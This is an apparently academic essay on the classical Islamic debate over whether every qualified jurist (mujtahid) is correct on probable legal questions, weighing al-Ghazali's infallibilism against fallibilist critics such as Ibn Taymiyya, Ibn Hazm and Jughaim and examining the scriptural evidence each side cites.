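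Al-Ghazali also makes a concession about questions that do have texts. A judge who wants to return property to its owner may believe lying witnesses and give it to the wrong man. Al-Ghazali lets people say that the judge was mistaken about what he was looking for, though he was right about God's ruling for him, which was to act on his assessment of the witnesses. He allows the same description wherever there is a text, and wherever a jurist applies a known rule to particular facts. When a jurist works out compensation for an injury, or how much support a relative needs, he says there is even a determinate truth with God, though God does not charge the jurist with finding it.

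Al-Ghazali could therefore accept that a Hanafi may have misunderstood what the Prophet said about guardians. He would deny only that the Hanafi missed a ruling that applied to him. Al-Ghazali's position is thus quite close to al-Shafi'i's where there are texts. His claim that there is nothing to miss applies only to cases without texts.

### How other theologians reached the doctrine

Al-Ghazali took his version of infallibilism from al-Baqillani, who was at least as committed to it. According to Namazi, al-Baqillani said he would not have counted al-Shafi'i as a legal theorist if al-Shafi'i had not accepted the doctrine. Both al-Ghazali and al-Baqillani were Ash'aris, and their school held that acts are good or bad only through God's command. An Ash'ari therefore has no reason to look for God's ruling in the act itself. Al-Ghazali accuses the jurists of thinking that "lawful" and "unlawful"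 describe things, as other people think "good" and "evil" do. For him these words describe what God has told a particular person to do. The meat of an animal that died by itself, for example, is lawful for a starving man but unlawful for a man with other food. Al-Ghazali uses such cases to answer the charge that infallibilism is contradictory.

The Mu'tazilis of Basra started from nearly the opposite belief. They thought that acts are good or bad independently of God's command, and that God commands what benefits people. But the benefit of an act can depend on the person's situation, as fasting may be good for a healthy man and bad for a sick one. Abu al-Hudhayl, Abu 'Ali and Abu Hashim al-Jubba'i could be infallibilists because they counted the jurist's opinion as part of his situation. God may know that the Hanafi is better off treating a woman's marriage without a guardian as valid and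 the Shafi'i better off treating it as void, given what each has honestly concluded. If the jurist's opinion made no difference, their belief would seem to favour fallibilism, because if such marriages harmed women, God should forbid them to all women, and a jurist who allowed them would be wrong.

This is easier to believe about some benefits than about others. People can obey God sincerely by following either opinion, but if the benefit of a ruling is that guardians protect women from bad husbands, a jurist's opinion makes no difference to how often the guardians succeed. A Mu'tazili would have to say either that such effects are not the benefits that decide probable questions, or that God makes them follow jurists' opinions. The Mu'tazili benefit differs from al-Ansari's compensating benefit because, in their view, there is no actual rule for anyone to miss.

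Al-Ghazali does not need to appeal to benefits, but he must hold that God's address reaches people only through something conclusive. A Mu'tazili need not be so strict about how God communicates, because on his view the benefit makes the ruling differ from one jurist to another. However, he must accept that people's honest opinions happen to match what is good for them.

### The most fitting ruling

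Some infallibilists held that the jurist should aim at the most fitting ruling, the one God would have given had He ruled. Al-Ghazali says that infallibilists disagreed about whether such a ruling exists, and he thought al-Shafi'i's words suggested that it does. On this view, a jurist who misses the most fitting ruling is still correct, since God never told anyone to follow it.

Suppose the most fitting ruling in the guardian case is that the marriage is void. The Hanafi has searched carefully, failed to find the best answer and done nothing wrong. A moderate fallibilist would say the same, but would call the best answer God's ruling. Critics therefore thought that this variant conceded the argument to the fallibilists, since it accepts that there is one best answer, that it exists before anyone reasons, and that some jurists miss it.

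A defender could argue that the difference in wording matters, because a law that a parliament would have passed if it had had time is not a law, and nobody can break it. This is true, but fallibilists who excuse honest error don't accuse the Hanafi of breaking a law either. He has the same reasons to search and the same duty to act on what he finds, whichever description he accepts.

It is also unclear what would make a particular ruling the one God would have given. A Mu'tazili could say it is the ruling that benefits people most. But if the same ruling is best for everyone, he can no longer say that the benefit varies with the jurist's opinion. Ash'aris hold that God does not have to rule for the sake of any benefit, so He might have ruled either way, and there may be no fact about which ruling He would have chosen.

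Al-Ghazali's own theory does not include a most fitting ruling, but he has trouble avoiding the idea. As Jughaim explains it, the jurist acts on what he thinks God's ruling would have been if God had issued one. Such an opinion seems like it could be true or false. If it can be false, al-Ghazali's theory does include something very like the most fitting ruling. Otherwise, he needs another account of what the opinion is about. His critics pressed him on what exactly the jurist is looking for.

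### What still counts as error

Infallibilists did not think that jurists never make mistakes. Al-Ghazali lists four kinds of error:

- The person is not qualified for ijtihad.
- He is qualified but stops before he has finished examining the question.
- He uses ijtihad on a question that already has a conclusive indicator.
- His conclusion contradicts a conclusive indicator.

A merchant who gives his views on guardianship makes the first error, even if al-Shafi'i would have agreed with him. A mujtahid who reads one report about guardians and looks no further makes the second. Someone who deliberates about whether the five daily prayers are obligatory makes the third, and if he decides that they are not, he also makes the fourth.

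For al-Ghazali, a jurist who misses a conclusive text he could have found is mistaken, and also sinful because he neglected the search. If the text was out of his reach, people may call him mistaken only in a loose sense, as with the worshippers who still faced Jerusalem. Effort therefore matters, and al-Ghazali requires as much of it as al-Amidi later did in his definition of ijtihad.

His standards for the jurist's learning are fairly lenient. The mujtahid needs to know the roughly five hundred Qur'anic verses on law, but he doesn't have to memorise them as long as he can find them. He may use a reliable collection of reports and trust the experts who compiled it. He must check that his answer does not contradict a consensus and be able to tell whether a later text has cancelled the one he is using. He does not need training in theology or knowledge of the detailed rules that earlier mujtahids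 produced.

Al-Ghazali also thinks someone can be a mujtahid on one question and not on another. A person who understands the principles of inheritance may answer a hard inheritance question even if he has never studied the reports about marriage without a guardian. In his view, a jurist who commits serious sins can still reason correctly and act on his own conclusion, but other people should not accept his rulings.

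How many jurists the doctrine covers in practice depends on these conditions. In *al-Mankhul*, his earliest work of legal theory, al-Ghazali denied that Abu Hanifa had been a mujtahid at all. According to Moosa, one of his reasons was that Abu Hanifa had used the wrong grammatical case in naming a mountain. Anyone who applied a condition this harshly could say that every mujtahid is correct and still dismiss the founder of a rival school. Al-Ghazali wrote about Abu Hanifa with respect later in life, and the standards of *al-Mustasfa* would make him much harder to exclude.

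Like most theorists, al-Ghazali did not apply infallibilism to theology, where he says that whoever misses the truth sins. He did not apply it to the dispute over infallibilism itself, either. He was certain that every mujtahid is correct on probable questions, and he called people who denied this mistaken. Jughaim thinks his certainty was rash, since other scholars examined the same arguments and found them weak.

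### Zysow on certainty and pragmatism

Zysow sees infallibilism as a way of restoring certainty to a law that had come to rely on probability. Consensus did the same on a smaller scale, because once scholars agreed on one of several probable answers, jurists could treat it as correct. Infallibilism was more radical because under it, a jurist's own conclusion was correct without anyone else's agreement.

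Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) describes part of this idea in *al-Mahsul*, his treatise on legal theory. He asks how law can be a kind of knowledge when jurists rely on opinions. He answers that when a mujtahid thinks it likely that a new case shares the basis of a known ruling, he is certain that he must act on that opinion. Fallibilists can accept this and still hold that the jurist may be wrong about God's ruling, whereas infallibilists deny that there is any further ruling for him to be wrong about.

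In his foreword to Zysow's book, Gleave notes that the jurists gain certainty, but there is no longer one thing they are all certain of. The Hanafi is certain that God requires him to treat the marriage as valid, and the Shafi'i is equally certain that God requires him to treat it as void. Neither can be certain whether women in general need a guardian, because on al-Ghazali's view God has no ruling for women in general. Fallibilists objected that infallibilism lets jurists derive conflicting rules from God's texts. Namazi, drawing on Zysow, reports their view that the texts do not conflict and that the rules derived from them should not conflict either.

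Zysow calls infallibilism a form of pragmatism and contrasts it with the realism of the fallibilists. Namazi credits this comparison to the twentieth-century American philosopher Arthur Pap, but his note cites Zysow's page, and Zysow seems to have taken only his account of pragmatism from Pap. On that account, pragmatists extend utilitarian thinking from ethics to the theory of knowledge and judge a belief by how well it serves the people who hold it. A realist asks whether the belief matches something that already existed. An infallibilist thinks there was no existing ruling for a probable legal opinion to match, so he can ask instead whether a qualified person reached it properly and whether it tells him what to do.

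The comparison suits the Mu'tazilis better than al-Ghazali, because they tied the ruling to what benefits the person who follows it. Al-Ghazali argues that God has told the Hanafi to follow his own opinion and has told him nothing else. He never argues that the opinion is correct because it is good for the Hanafi to hold it. He is a realist about God's commands and treats what God has said as a plain fact, but he thinks there are fewer commands than fallibilists suppose.

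Infallibilism may have appealed partly for practical reasons. Jurists' opinions multiplied with every generation, and theorists needed a way to accept as many of them as they reasonably could. Gleave mentions Zysow's suggestion that the doctrine helped to politically unite the Zaydis, a branch of Shi'ism. Several reform movements rejected infallibilism.

### Jughaim's charge that al-Ghazali undermines analogy

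Jughaim thinks that al-Ghazali, one of the great defenders of analogy, gave its opponents their best argument. To reason by analogy, a jurist has to know why a ruling applies to the known case. The Prophet forbade people to exchange wheat for an unequal amount of wheat. Jurists extended the ban to other goods, but they disagreed about whether its basis, or cause, was that wheat is food, that people sell it by measure, or that it is a staple. Al-Ghazali says none of these is the cause in itself. For him, a cause is only a sign, and if a jurist thinks measure is the sign, it is the sign for that jurist.

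Jughaim asks why anyone should then call it a cause in God's law, when it would be more accurate to call it the Hanafis' cause or the Shafi'is' cause. He compares al-Ghazali with Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), the leading theorist of the Zahiri school, which rejected analogy. Ibn Hazm said that people who use analogy claim to know things about God that only God could have told them. If the ban on unequal exchange has no real cause, Ibn Hazm seems to have been right. He would even be right, on al-Ghazali's principle, to say that the ban has no cause and covers only the goods the Prophet named.

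Al-Ghazali has a fairly good answer. Ibn Hazm's complaint applies most directly to a fallibilist, who says on probable evidence that measure is the reason God had in mind. Al-Ghazali's jurist says only that measure seems to him to be the sign, and that God has told jurists to act on such opinions. Ibn Hazm would deny that God has told them this. Al-Ghazali could reply that the validity of analogy is a question with a definite answer, so infallibilism does not imply that Ibn Hazm's answer is correct. He also turned the charge around, saying that anyone who believes in one correct answer should give up analogy and reports from individual transmitters, as the strict fallibilists had done.

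This does not answer the whole objection. A jurist who thinks measure is probably the sign must think it is probably the sign of something, but al-Ghazali says it becomes a sign only because the jurist thinks so. It is hard to see how a jurist who believed this could form the opinion in the first place.

Jughaim also accuses al-Ghazali of contradicting himself. Al-Ghazali warns that a jurist may miss the cause that God has in view and pick another. He says that God lays down the causes of rulings as well as the rulings themselves, and that jurists have to establish a cause from the Qur'an, the Prophet's practice, consensus or inference. Yet he also says that no particular feature of the known case is the cause with God, and that a jurist therefore cannot miss it. Jughaim's references place both statements on the same page of *al-Mustasfa*, so al-Ghazali is unlikely to have overlooked a contradiction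 between them. He may have been listing the ways an analogy can go wrong if there is one correct answer, and then adding that infallibilists don't recognise this one. He could also say that a text sometimes names the cause of a ruling, and that infallibilism covers only causes that jurists have to infer. Jughaim replies that the chapter doesn't seem to separate the two kinds of cause.

Finally, Jughaim asks why a mujtahid should have any advantage over a layperson where no text applies. A trader knows better than a jurist what damaged goods were worth, and anyone can work out the direction of prayer. If the ruling follows whatever opinion a person finds most likely, an experienced layperson's opinion ought to be as good as a jurist's. Al-Ghazali could accept this about the price of the goods, since he holds that a person can be competent in one matter and not in others, but he would not accept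 it about guardians or wheat. A layperson cannot tell that no conclusive text settles a question unless he knows the texts, and he cannot draw an analogy from a ruling he has never studied. Al-Ghazali also holds that people are free of an obligation until a text, or an analogy from one, imposes it, so a layperson who invents an obligation because it seems sensible has no reason to believe in it.

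## The scriptural evidence and how each side reads it

Both camps also appeal to the Qur'an, to hadiths (reports of what the Prophet said or did) and to the conduct of his Companions. Most disputants agree that God does not blame a careful jurist, so a text that only excuses him favors neither side. Fallibilists need a text showing that a ruling already existed for the jurist to miss, while infallibilists need one showing that two conflicting rulings were both right, not just that God accepted both.

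### The judge's two rewards

The Companion 'Amr ibn al-'As reported the Prophet as saying that a judge who practises ijtihad has two rewards if he is right and one if he errs. Al-Bukhari and Muslim, whose hadith collections Sunnis trust most, both include this hadith. Safaa Mahmoud (2023), in *Rectifying and debunking the Mujtahids between truth and metaphor*, treats it as the basis of the whole dispute.

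The Yemeni jurist al-Shawkani (d. 1834) thought the hadith settled the matter. Al Janabi, in *Being wrong in Diligence of Islamic Fundamentalists*, quotes his argument that the Prophet divided mujtahids into those who are right and those who err, and that the division would be pointless if all of them were right. Al-Shawkani also used the hadith against the strict fallibilists, because the Prophet promised a reward to the mujtahid who errs, whom they accuse of sin.

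Infallibilists can try to argue from the single reward. As Mahmoud describes the choice, either the reward is literal, and every mujtahid is correct because God rewards him, or it is a figure of speech for the lifting of sin, and only one mujtahid is correct. But al-Shafi'i took the reward literally and still thought the jurist who received it had missed the answer. It would also be hard to explain why one judge gets twice as much if a reward were enough to make both right.

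A better reply is that the Prophet was talking about a judge, and judges often get facts wrong. In another hadith, which Al-Hammad cites, the Prophet says that he is only human and that one litigant may argue better than another. If he awards a man something that belongs to his brother, the man should not take it, because it is a piece of the Fire. A judge who believes a persuasive liar has erred, even if he has the law right.

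However, the hadith of two rewards does not limit the error to facts, and judges also have to work out the law. The fallibilist reading is simpler because it takes "errs" to cover anything a judge can get wrong. But fallibilists often overstate what the hadith proves. The Prophet said what happens if a judge errs, and it does not follow that every case has a correct answer.

The hadith is harder to reconcile with al-Ghazali's claim that error and sin always go together, because in it the judge errs and God rewards him. Al-Ghazali has to say that the Prophet used "errs" loosely.

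### David, Solomon and the straying sheep

In the Qur'an (21:78–79), David and Solomon judge a case about a field into which other people's sheep had strayed. God says that He made Solomon understand the case and gave both men judgement and knowledge. He does not say what either ruled. Commentators usually explain that David gave the sheep to the field's owner as compensation, while Solomon let the field's owner keep the sheep and use their milk and wool only until the sheep's owner had restored the crop.

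Nobody disputes the authenticity of a Qur'anic verse, so the argument is entirely about meaning. Fallibilists argue from the words about Solomon that if both he and David had been right, God would have had no reason to single one of them out. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi added that God praised David's effort and did not blame him, which counts against the view that error is a sin. Al Janabi quotes a similar remark by al-Hasan al-Basri (d. 728), an early scholar who thought judges would have been lost without this example. He said that God praised Solomon for his knowledge and excused David for his ijtihad.

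Infallibilists rely on God's statement that He gave both David and Solomon judgement and knowledge. Namazi reports their argument that God could not have said this if David had been wrong. Al-Amidi replied that God may have meant the two men's general ability to interpret indicators and derive law from them. This reply is convincing, since a learned judge can still decide a particular case wrongly.

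Infallibilists also have to explain what Solomon understood and David did not. Those who believe in a most fitting ruling can say that Solomon found it and that David was correct without finding it. Those who reject that idea might say that God revealed a new ruling to Solomon, but "understand" is an odd word for receiving a new law, and both men were judging the same case. The fallibilist reading is again more natural. On that reading, the story provides one case with a better and a worse answer, a lawsuit over damages in which it is easy to believe that one settlement was fairer than the other.

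### The afternoon prayer on the way to Banu Qurayza

After the Battle of the Trench in 627, the Prophet sent his Companions against the Banu Qurayza, a Jewish tribe of Medina, and told them that nobody was to pray the afternoon prayer except at the Banu Qurayza's settlement. The time for the prayer came while some were still on the road. One group refused to pray until they arrived. The other prayed on the way, saying that the Prophet had not meant them to delay the prayer. When he heard about this, he rebuked neither group. Al-Bukhari and Muslim transmit the story.

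This incident is one of the better infallibilist proofs, because the two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same instruction and the Prophet, who gave it, was there to correct them. Al Janabi answers that the Prophet is not known to have told them they were both right. Al-Shawkani likewise thought the Prophet's silence showed only that what each group did was good enough. Like al-Shafi'i, he distinguished fulfilling one's duty from reaching the right answer.

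Ibn Taymiyya judged that the group who prayed on the road were more correct. Those who waited were following the general wording of the order, he said, while those who prayed had reason to think that its purpose was to make everyone hurry.

Ibn Taymiyya's approach makes sense because the Prophet must have meant something by the order. This also makes the story less useful to infallibilists than it first appears, since al-Ghazali's claim that there is no right answer to miss applies only to cases without texts. Fallibilists might have expected the Prophet to say which group had understood him, but the order had served its purpose by then, so he had little reason to. The story fits both doctrines about equally well, and it clearly refutes only the view that one of the groups sinned.

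### The Companions as stars

Infallibilists also cite a saying that the Companions are like the stars, and that people will find guidance whichever of them they follow. They conclude that if a person finds guidance by following any of the Companions, all of them must have been right, even where they disagreed about the law.

The saying has a poor chain of transmission. Al-Daraqutni, a tenth-century hadith scholar, recorded it from the Companion Jabir through Sallam ibn Sulayman and al-Harith ibn Ghusayn. Al-Hammad collects critics' judgments of these two transmitters. Abu Hatim considered Sallam "not strong", and Ibn 'Adi rejected his hadiths. Ibn 'Abd al-Barr said that al-Harith was unknown and that the chain could not support an argument. Ibn Hazm also dismissed the saying.

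According to Namazi, al-Amidi accepted that the saying covers all the Companions but denied that it tells people to follow them in everything. His reply did not depend on the saying's chain of transmission. Al-Hammad suggests one possible limit, that the Prophet was telling people to trust what the Companions transmitted from him and was not talking about the Companions' own opinions.

Rida Sadr, a Shi'i scholar whose objections Namazi lists, thought it circular to accept a Companion's report of the saying on the ground that every Companion is a guide. He also objected that the saying would make the most ignorant Companion as good a guide as the most learned, and would let people take guidance from contradictory reports. The last objection will not trouble an infallibilist, who already believes that God can require different things of different people. Sadr himself took the saying to mean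 that the stars guide people together. On this reading people should follow the Companions only where they all agree, which is hard to reconcile with the words "whichever of them you follow".

If the saying were authentic, the infallibilist reading would be closer to its words than Sadr's. But fallibilists could still accept the saying without restricting it. A layperson who follows a qualified Companion has done what God asks of him, and it is reasonable to call him guided even if the Companion was wrong about the ruling.

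### Companions who thought they might be wrong

Several Companions warned that their opinions might be wrong. When asked about *kalala*, a term in the Qur'an's inheritance verses, Abu Bakr took it to mean a person who leaves neither parent nor child. He said that if his opinion was right, it came from God, and if it was wrong, from himself and from Satan. 'Umar told his scribe to record a ruling as 'Umar's opinion and to add that any mistake in it was 'Umar's. He swore that he did not know whether he had got another case right.

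Ibn Mas'ud made the best-known remark of this kind when he had to decide what a widow was due. Her husband had died before consummating the marriage and without agreeing on a dower, the payment a husband owes his wife. He gave his opinion with the same warning as Abu Bakr and awarded her the usual dower for women like her. Another Companion then testified that the Prophet had ruled the same way in a similar case.

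Fallibilists take these remarks as evidence that the Companions believed there was a right answer and that they could miss it. Infallibilists reply that "error" here means something narrower. In Al-Hammad's summary, the word covers roughly the errors on al-Ghazali's list: being unqualified, searching carelessly, or going against a text, a consensus or a clear analogy. His example of the lying witnesses adds mistakes about facts.

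This explains most of the remarks quite well. Abu Bakr was interpreting a word in the Qur'an, so there was a text he could misread. Ibn Mas'ud could not be sure that the Prophet had never ruled on such a widow, and in fact the Prophet had. Knowledge of the Prophet's rulings was scattered among many people, so even a Companion who fully accepted al-Ghazali's theory would have had reason to warn that he might be wrong.

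The reply also fits some cases in which Companions withdrew their opinions, since an infallibilist can say that each Companion had missed a proof and changed his mind when he heard of it. Al Janabi retells two such cases from al-Khatib. Ibn Mas'ud told a man who had not yet slept with his wife that he could divorce her and marry her mother. The man did so and had children with the mother. When Ibn Mas'ud visited Medina, other Companions told him that the marriage was unlawful, and he went back to Kufa and ordered the couple to separate even though they had children. Abu Hurayra used to teach that a person who woke in a state of major ritual impurity had broken his fast. When he learned that this was wrong, he told people that the ruling had come only from him.

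'Ali's criticism of two other Companions is harder to explain in this way. 'Umar, as caliph, summoned a pregnant woman, and she miscarried from fright. 'Uthman and 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf told 'Umar he owed nothing, because he was only keeping discipline. 'Ali said that if they had practised ijtihad, they had erred, and if they had not, they had deceived 'Umar. He thought 'Umar owed compensation for the child, and 'Umar accepted this.

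In Al Janabi's version of the story, nobody cites a text about a ruler who frightens someone by sending for her. 'Ali allows that the other two may have done their work as jurists, but still says they erred. An infallibilist could answer that they missed a clear analogy, perhaps with accidental killing, for which the Qur'an requires compensation. But an analogy that two leading Companions overlooked was not very clear. If infallibilists treat every such disagreement as a missed proof, few probable questions will remain on which every mujtahid is correct.

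The same reply works better for the hadith of two rewards, though only part of it applies. The hadith cannot be about an unqualified or careless judge, because the judge it describes has practised ijtihad and is promised a reward. It could still be about a careful judge who misses a fact, or a text that was out of his reach. Such a judge makes a real mistake but could deserve one reward for his effort, so infallibilists can accept the hadith without giving up their doctrine. However, they have to read "errs" as "errs where there was something definite to find", a condition the Prophet did not state, while fallibilists can take the word as it stands.

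### Companions who left disagreements alone

The infallibilists' best evidence from the Companions is that they let one another act on opposing views and let ordinary people follow whichever Companion they wished. Abu Bakr made Zayd ibn Thabit a judge although the two disagreed about matters including a grandfather's inheritance. 'Umar appointed Ubayy ibn Ka'b and Shurayh, who differed from him on many questions. Infallibilists argue that the Companions could not all have agreed to approve of error.

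Al-Khatib asked whether any Companion had said he approved of a ruling opposed to his own, or whether infallibilists were only inferring it. He said nobody had reported such a statement. When they answered that no Companion had called another mistaken either, he pointed to reports in which several Companions had done so.

Al-Hammad thinks the appointments show that the caliphs were not certain of their own opinions. That is plausible, but a caliph might also appoint someone who disagrees with him because he thinks they are both right, or simply because he wants a competent judge. We cannot tell from the appointments which of these reasons Abu Bakr and 'Umar had.

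'Umar's statements seem to support both sides. He once ruled that a dead woman's full brothers inherited nothing while her half-brothers through her mother shared a third of the estate. In a later case of the same kind, he let the full brothers share in the third. When someone reminded him of his earlier decision, he answered that it stood as they had decided it then, and the new one stood as they were deciding it now. This answer suits infallibilists, although a fallibilist judge might also give it to avoid reopening old cases. But in a letter to Abu Musa al-Ash'ari, 'Umar told him to correct a judgement if he came to see that it was wrong, because "the truth is ancient" and nothing cancels it. This sounds fallibilist, unless 'Umar meant only truths that a text had already made plain.

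### From pardon to a prior ruling

The evidence that God excuses honest error is very strong. In Qur'an 33:5, God tells believers that they are not to blame for their mistakes, only for what their hearts intend, and Al-Hammad quotes an argument that this includes jurists and judges. Al-Amidi appealed to reports about the Companions that he thought were too widely transmitted for anyone to doubt. The Companions disagreed throughout their generation without accusing one another of sin for it, though they would have condemned at once anyone who denied that murder was forbidden.

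Strict fallibilists have one good text. After the Battle of Badr in 624, the Muslims took ransom for their prisoners against 'Umar's advice. God then told them (8:68) that a terrible punishment would have reached them but for a decree He had already made. In one hadith, the Prophet says that only 'Umar would have escaped it. Strict fallibilists argue that an error that deserved such a punishment must have been a sin. However, the punishment never came, and the decree that prevented it looks much like the pardon that other fallibilists believe in. Al-Hammad misleadingly attributes the strict view to al-Baqillani and al-Ghazali, who were both infallibilists.

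Texts that show a ruling in place before anyone reasons about it are much rarer, and some that fallibilists cite do not help them. The Prophet said that of three judges, two are in the Fire and one is in Paradise. The two cannot include an honest judge, because that would contradict the hadith of two rewards. The Prophet also told Ibn Mas'ud that the most knowledgeable person is the one who best sees the truth when people disagree. Al-Khatib inferred that people who disagree cannot all have found it. Infallibilists can accept this inference for definite questions and say that the Prophet meant those.

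Muslim transmits the strongest text on this point, the Prophet's instruction to military commanders. If the people of a besieged fortress offer to surrender on the terms of God's judgement, the commander should refuse and offer them his own judgement instead, because he does not know whether he will hit upon God's judgement about them. Al-Hammad thinks this addresses the disputed point directly. It is hard to see why the commander should worry about missing God's judgement if God's judgement for him is whatever he concludes after careful thought.

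Infallibilists could answer that God was still revealing the law, so a new revelation might have overturned the commander's decision before he got home. This would explain the warning, but the Prophet did not give it as his reason. Fallibilists therefore have the stronger argument about the fortress, as they do about Solomon and the sheep. To conclude from these cases that there is a ruling on every question a jurist may face, they still need something like al-Shafi'i's principle that God has left either a rule or an indication for everything that befalls a Muslim. An infallibilist can accept that careful people make mistakes and that God forgives them, and still deny that the principle holds where no text exists.

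## Whether infallibilism is coherent

The stories of Solomon's judgement and the besieged fortress could at most show that infallibilism is false. Many critics made the more serious charge that it could not possibly be true, because anyone who accepts it has to contradict himself.

### One marriage, valid and void

The simplest form of the charge needs only the slogan and an ordinary disagreement:

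1. If a jurist is correct, things are as he says they are.
2. The Hanafi says that the marriage is valid, and the Shafi'i says that it is void.
3. Both are correct.
4. So the marriage is both valid and void.

Al-Ghazali replies that a ruling always applies to someone in particular. Only the starving, for example, may eat carrion. In a passage that Jughaim quotes, he adds that a woman is lawful to her husband and unlawful to a stranger, and that prayer is a duty for a woman who is ritually pure but forbidden to one who is menstruating. He says there would be a contradiction only if the same thing were both lawful and unlawful for the same person, in the same state and in the same respect.

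Ibn Hazm, who rejected infallibilism, used almost the same test. He was willing to call two answers correct if they were compatible, but he objected to saying that a beast of prey is both lawful and unlawful for people who are not starving. Al-Ghazali would divide these people further, by what each has honestly concluded. The dispute then depends on whether an opinion can change a person's situation in the way that hunger does.

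Jughaim thinks infallibilism is incoherent. The ruling on an act can vary with circumstances. Carrion is forbidden because it is harmful, but a starving man may eat it because refusing it risks a greater harm, and marriage makes sex between two people a different act from fornication. In each case the ruling has a cause, and it applies to everyone in whom the cause is present. When two jurists disagree, however, only their opinions differ. Jughaim imagines a man who asks a mujtahid whether he may exchange apples for a larger quantity of apples. The mujtahid says he may, because the rules on usury do not cover apples. A second mujtahid says that they do. If both are correct, the exchange is both lawful and unlawful for the same man at the same time.

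Al-Ghazali can escape the contradiction by saying that neither answer is God's ruling for the man until the man has settled which mujtahid to follow. He can also say that opinions do change a person's situation, because God has told jurists to act on them. But these replies change what the jurists were claiming. The Shafi'i thought that the Prophet had made a guardian a condition of all marriages, not just those that Shafi'is have to judge. If the Shafi'i becomes an infallibilist, he can still call the marriage void for himself, but he has to give up his original reason.

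### Two armies under opposite orders

Rulings that vary from person to person cause little trouble when each person acts alone. It is harder to see how they work when two people share an act, such as a marriage whose validity the husband and wife dispute. Ibn Taymiyya argued from a larger case of the same kind, a war, in his short *Reply to Those Who Say That Every Mujtahid Is Correct*. Abdulrahman Al Ibrahim published the treatise in 2017 from a single seven-leaf manuscript. He warns that the copyist knew little and wrote badly, so Al Ibrahim had to supply some words.

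The war was between the caliph 'Ali, whose army came from Iraq, and the Syrians who refused to obey him. Ibn Hamid, an earlier scholar of Ibn Taymiyya's Hanbali school, had listed three views of the Companions who fought in the civil wars: both sides were right, only 'Ali was right, or one side was right but nobody can say which. He attributed all three to the school's founder, Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855), who had told people not to discuss the Companions' quarrels. Ibn Taymiyya answered that keeping quiet about a quarrel does not mean approving of both parties. He thought that God had not ordered either side to fight, and that both would have done better not to.

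Ibn Taymiyya notes that the Iraqis were fighting to make the Syrians obey, and the Syrians were fighting to avoid obeying. If both were correct in the infallibilist's sense, he argues, God had ordered each to fight the other. If God had also ordered the Syrians to obey, He could not have ordered them to resist. Otherwise, He had ordered the Iraqis to attack people for refusing something He never asked of them.

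An infallibilist could answer that opposite orders need not contradict each other. A law teacher may tell two students to argue opposite sides of a case and want each to try to win. But neither student needs to believe anything about what the other owes him. The Iraqis thought they were entitled to fight only because the Syrians had a duty to obey. An Iraqi who accepted infallibilism would realise that Syrians who had honestly concluded otherwise had no such duty, and he would no longer have a reason to attack them.

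Ibn Taymiyya expects his opponents to retreat to the claim that God only ordered the Iraqis to *believe* that obedience was a duty and the Syrians to believe that it was not. He replies that obeying 'Ali is an act, which God either ordered or did not, so in either case God ordered one army to believe something false. If his opponents say that there was no fact either way, then God ordered both armies to believe in something that did not exist.

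Al-Ghazali could accept part of this. On his theory, a Syrian who believes that God has not ordered him to obey is right about himself, but an Iraqi who believes that God has ordered the Syrians to obey is wrong about them. His reply about carrion therefore saves infallibilism from a formal contradiction, but it works badly when one person's ruling depends on what another person must do, as it does in most of the law of contracts, marriage and punishment.

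### Whether God orders anyone to act on a mistake

Ibn Taymiyya also tries to explain why infallibilism appeals to jurists. They often say that God orders a mujtahid to act on his opinion, and it seems to follow that a mujtahid who does so has done exactly what God wanted. Ibn Taymiyya calls this wording careless and says it has led people into error. He says that God ordered people to do what is right as far as they can, and that neither the Qur'an nor the Prophet ordered anyone to act on a mistake.

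He gives the example of a judge who questions two witnesses and finds no fault with them, although they are lying. God ordered the judge to rule justly, not to rule on the word of these two men, and the judge came as close to doing so as he could. The judge's false belief resulted from his inquiry but was not part of what God ordered, just as a man who obeys an order to eat becomes full without having been ordered to become full.

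Ibn Taymiyya compares the mujtahid's mistake to that of an archer who aims carefully at a target and hits a bystander. Nobody would say that the archer was permitted to make that particular shot, let alone ordered to. He hit the bystander because he was able to shoot but not skilled enough to hit the target.

A similar case divided theologians from jurists. A man prays believing he is ritually pure, and later remembers that he was not. Theologians, including infallibilists such as al-Baqillani, said his prayer had satisfied God's order, while jurists said it had not, because he has to pray again. Ibn Taymiyya sides with the jurists, arguing that the man had not yet performed the prayer God ordered and must do so once he remembers. If he never remembers, he has left part of his duty undone, but God will not punish him for it.

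Ibn Taymiyya adds that a mistake still reduces the reward. A judge who errs receives one reward instead of two, whereas someone who knows what is right and wants to do it, but is physically unable to, receives the same reward as a person who does it.

Ibn Hazm had made the same point more briefly. He said that God ordered jurists to search for the truth and to find it, and that people go wrong when they confuse the search with whatever the searcher concludes.

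If Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn Hazm are right, al-Ghazali's main argument fails at an earlier step than most fallibilists thought. Fallibilists usually agree with al-Ghazali that God requires a jurist to act on his conclusion, but deny that the conclusion is God's ruling on the case. Ibn Taymiyya denies the requirement itself. This is awkward if the judge refuses to rule on the two witnesses' evidence because he dislikes the man they support. His decision happens to be right, since they were lying, but he has clearly done wrong. Ibn Taymiyya can say that the judge disobeyed the order to be as just as he could. But for a judge who has only this evidence, being as just as he can seems to mean acting on it. Ibn Taymiyya's position is therefore closer to ordinary fallibilism than he makes it sound.

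### What the jurist is looking for

Another argument is that a person who searches must suppose there is something to find. A jurist who studies the guardian question appears to be searching for God's ruling on it. But if he believed al-Ghazali, he would think there was no ruling until he had finished, so he could not be searching for one.

Al-Ghazali answers that the jurist "seeks the opinion", not the permission or prohibition itself, and that God's ruling comes into existence once the jurist has formed that opinion. Jughaim finds this backwards, since people's opinions ought to follow God's rulings. He also asks why anyone should seek an opinion at all. If God has required nothing in a worldly matter, he argues, people can do what seems useful without attributing their choice to Him. If the matter concerns worship, or what is lawful and unlawful, the absence of evidence means God has left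 people free, and nobody is entitled to guess.

Al-Ghazali can answer the second complaint. God requires the jurist to examine the question properly, and a person can have a duty to look into a matter before anything else about it is settled. The first complaint is more serious because nobody can simply seek an opinion. If the jurist only wanted to have one, he could toss a coin and talk himself into the result, but he wants the opinion that the evidence best supports.

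The phrase "best supports" seems to imply that there is a right answer after all. If the evidence about guardians supports one conclusion better than the other, then one of the jurists has weighed it badly, even if God never ruled on the matter. He would have done his duty, but his reasoning would still be mistaken. Al-Ghazali avoids this by denying that probable evidence has any strength apart from its effect on a particular mind. But then a jurist who tosses a coin has done nothing wrong as long as he ends up convinced, and it is hard to say what careful study would add.

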